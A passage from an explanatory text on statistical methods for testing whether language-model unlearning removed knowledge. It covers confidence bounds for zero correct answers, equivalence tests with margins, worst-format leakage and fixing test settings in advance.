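| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Extraction strength depends on how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Dorna and colleagues rank extraction strength first overall and exact memorisation second. Word overlap, which many studies still use, is one of the weaker measures.

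The first test shows whether a measure can distinguish a model that learned the facts from one that never did. None of those 60 models had undergone unlearning, so a measure could score 1 and still miss facts that a model retains but doesn't reveal. The stress test can detect some of this hidden knowledge, but only what these two treatments bring out. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of grading to models that also handle images.

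### What no correct answers can show

Suppose an unlearned model gets none of 400 free-answer questions right, and a reference model would also score about zero. The true rate of correct answers could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no correct answers is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%,

which is the upper 95% bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same figure.) The tester can say that the model answers fewer than about 0.75% of such questions correctly. The bound covers only questions of that kind in that format. It does not extend to multiple choice, another language or a picture.

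The trials also have to be independent, and test questions often aren't. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions but only 20 authors. If a model tended to remember either everything about an author or nothing, the test would amount to 20 trials, and the bound would rise to 14%.

Users can also ask the same question many times. If a tester draws 400 random answers to one question and none is correct, the bound of 0.75% applies to each attempt. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts would get the correct answer at least once 53% of the time. To show that this would happen less than 5% of the time, the tester would need about 5,800 answers without a success. If a model could guess the answer, the tester instead needs to compare its success rate with the reference model's over the same number of attempts.

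### How close is close enough?

When the reference model scores above zero, the tester needs to show that the unlearned model's score is close to it. Suppose the unlearned model gets 28% and the reference model 26% on 1,273 questions, the size of WMDP's biology test. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.26, but this doesn't show that the models know the same amount, for the same reason that a high forget quality on 40 questions proves little.

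An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then has to show that the true difference lies within it. At the usual 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference must fit entirely inside the margin. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error is

√(0.28 × 0.72/1,273 + 0.26 × 0.74/1,273) ≈ 1.76 percentage points,

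and the interval is 2 ± 1.645 × 1.76, or about −0.9 to 4.9 points. The models are therefore equivalent at a margin of five points but not at a margin of three. With a short test the interval is wide and the claim fails, whereas forget quality is easier to pass the fewer questions there are.

With this many questions, a test with a three-point margin would pass only if the two scores were almost identical. If they differed by two points, passing would take about 10,700 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions and analysing the answers in pairs narrows the interval. If exactly one of the two models was right on 20% of the questions, the interval would shrink to about −0.1 to 4.1 points, but the test would still fail because the upper end is above three.

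The margin should depend on the gap between the base model's score and the reference model's. If the base model scored 65% and the reference model 26%, a five-point margin would allow about 13% of the gap to remain. On the cloze test in *Deep Ignorance*, the model trained on ordinary data scored only about 11 points higher than the models trained on filtered data, so the same margin would allow nearly half of the gap to remain.

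A single reference model may also be unusual by chance. Training several with different random seeds shows how much their scores vary, and a margin smaller than that variation makes little sense.

### Combining formats

The way a tester combines results from several formats can decide the verdict. For example, Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by three scores from 0 to 1, for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness. The privacy score reflects whether someone could tell from the model's behaviour that the forget set had been in its training data. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting, 0.003 for privacy and 0.79 for usefulness. It came last because they combined the scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. With an ordinary average it would have come second. Its high forgetting score is also not a strength, since the reference model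 scored only 0.31. SimNPO came first overall with a forgetting score of 0.32, almost exactly the reference level.

An average over formats can hide a leak in the same way. A model that scores 0% in nine formats and 60% in the tenth averages 6%, and adding more formats in which it fails would lower the average further. Averages suit claims about ordinary use if the tester weights each format by how often people use it. A claim of absence covers every format, so it depends on the one where the model reveals the most. Because a model without the knowledge scores higher in some formats than in others, the tester should subtract the reference model's score in each format before looking for the largest leak.

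Ranking methods by their worst question style instead of their average changes the order in the study by Gupta and colleagues. NPO leaked least on average, but SimNPO leaked least when each method was judged by its worst style. This difference may be due to chance, because each style used only 40 questions. If a method's true leakage were 75% in all eight styles and the results were independent, the highest of the eight measured rates would still average about 85%. A tester who finds unusually high leakage in one format should therefore measure it again with new questions.

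The upper bounds need a similar correction. If a model gives no correct answers to 400 questions in each of eight formats, the bound is 0.75% for each format alone, but about 1.3% if it has to hold for all eight at once.

Bounds of this kind cover only the formats tested. Even if a tester could draw formats at random from everything users might try, up to 31% of all formats could still leak after eight clean results, and lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 clean results. Nobody has a complete list of formats to draw from, and actual studies use the ones researchers happened to think of.

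The tester should therefore fix the formats, scoring rules, number of attempts and margin before seeing any results. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a developer who chose the format afterwards could have reported AltPO's 45% leakage in one style and left out its 90% in another. Choosing among models after seeing their scores can also make unlearning look more complete than it is. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trial settings for each method. If 27 equally good versions were each scored on the 1,273-question test and their errors were independent, the lowest score would fall about 2.5 points below the true level by chance. The final test needs questions, and preferably some formats, that were not used to choose the model. Testers can still search freely for other ways to draw out the target. Any confirmed leak counts against a claim of absence, but an unsuccessful search does not lower the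 bounds from the planned tests.
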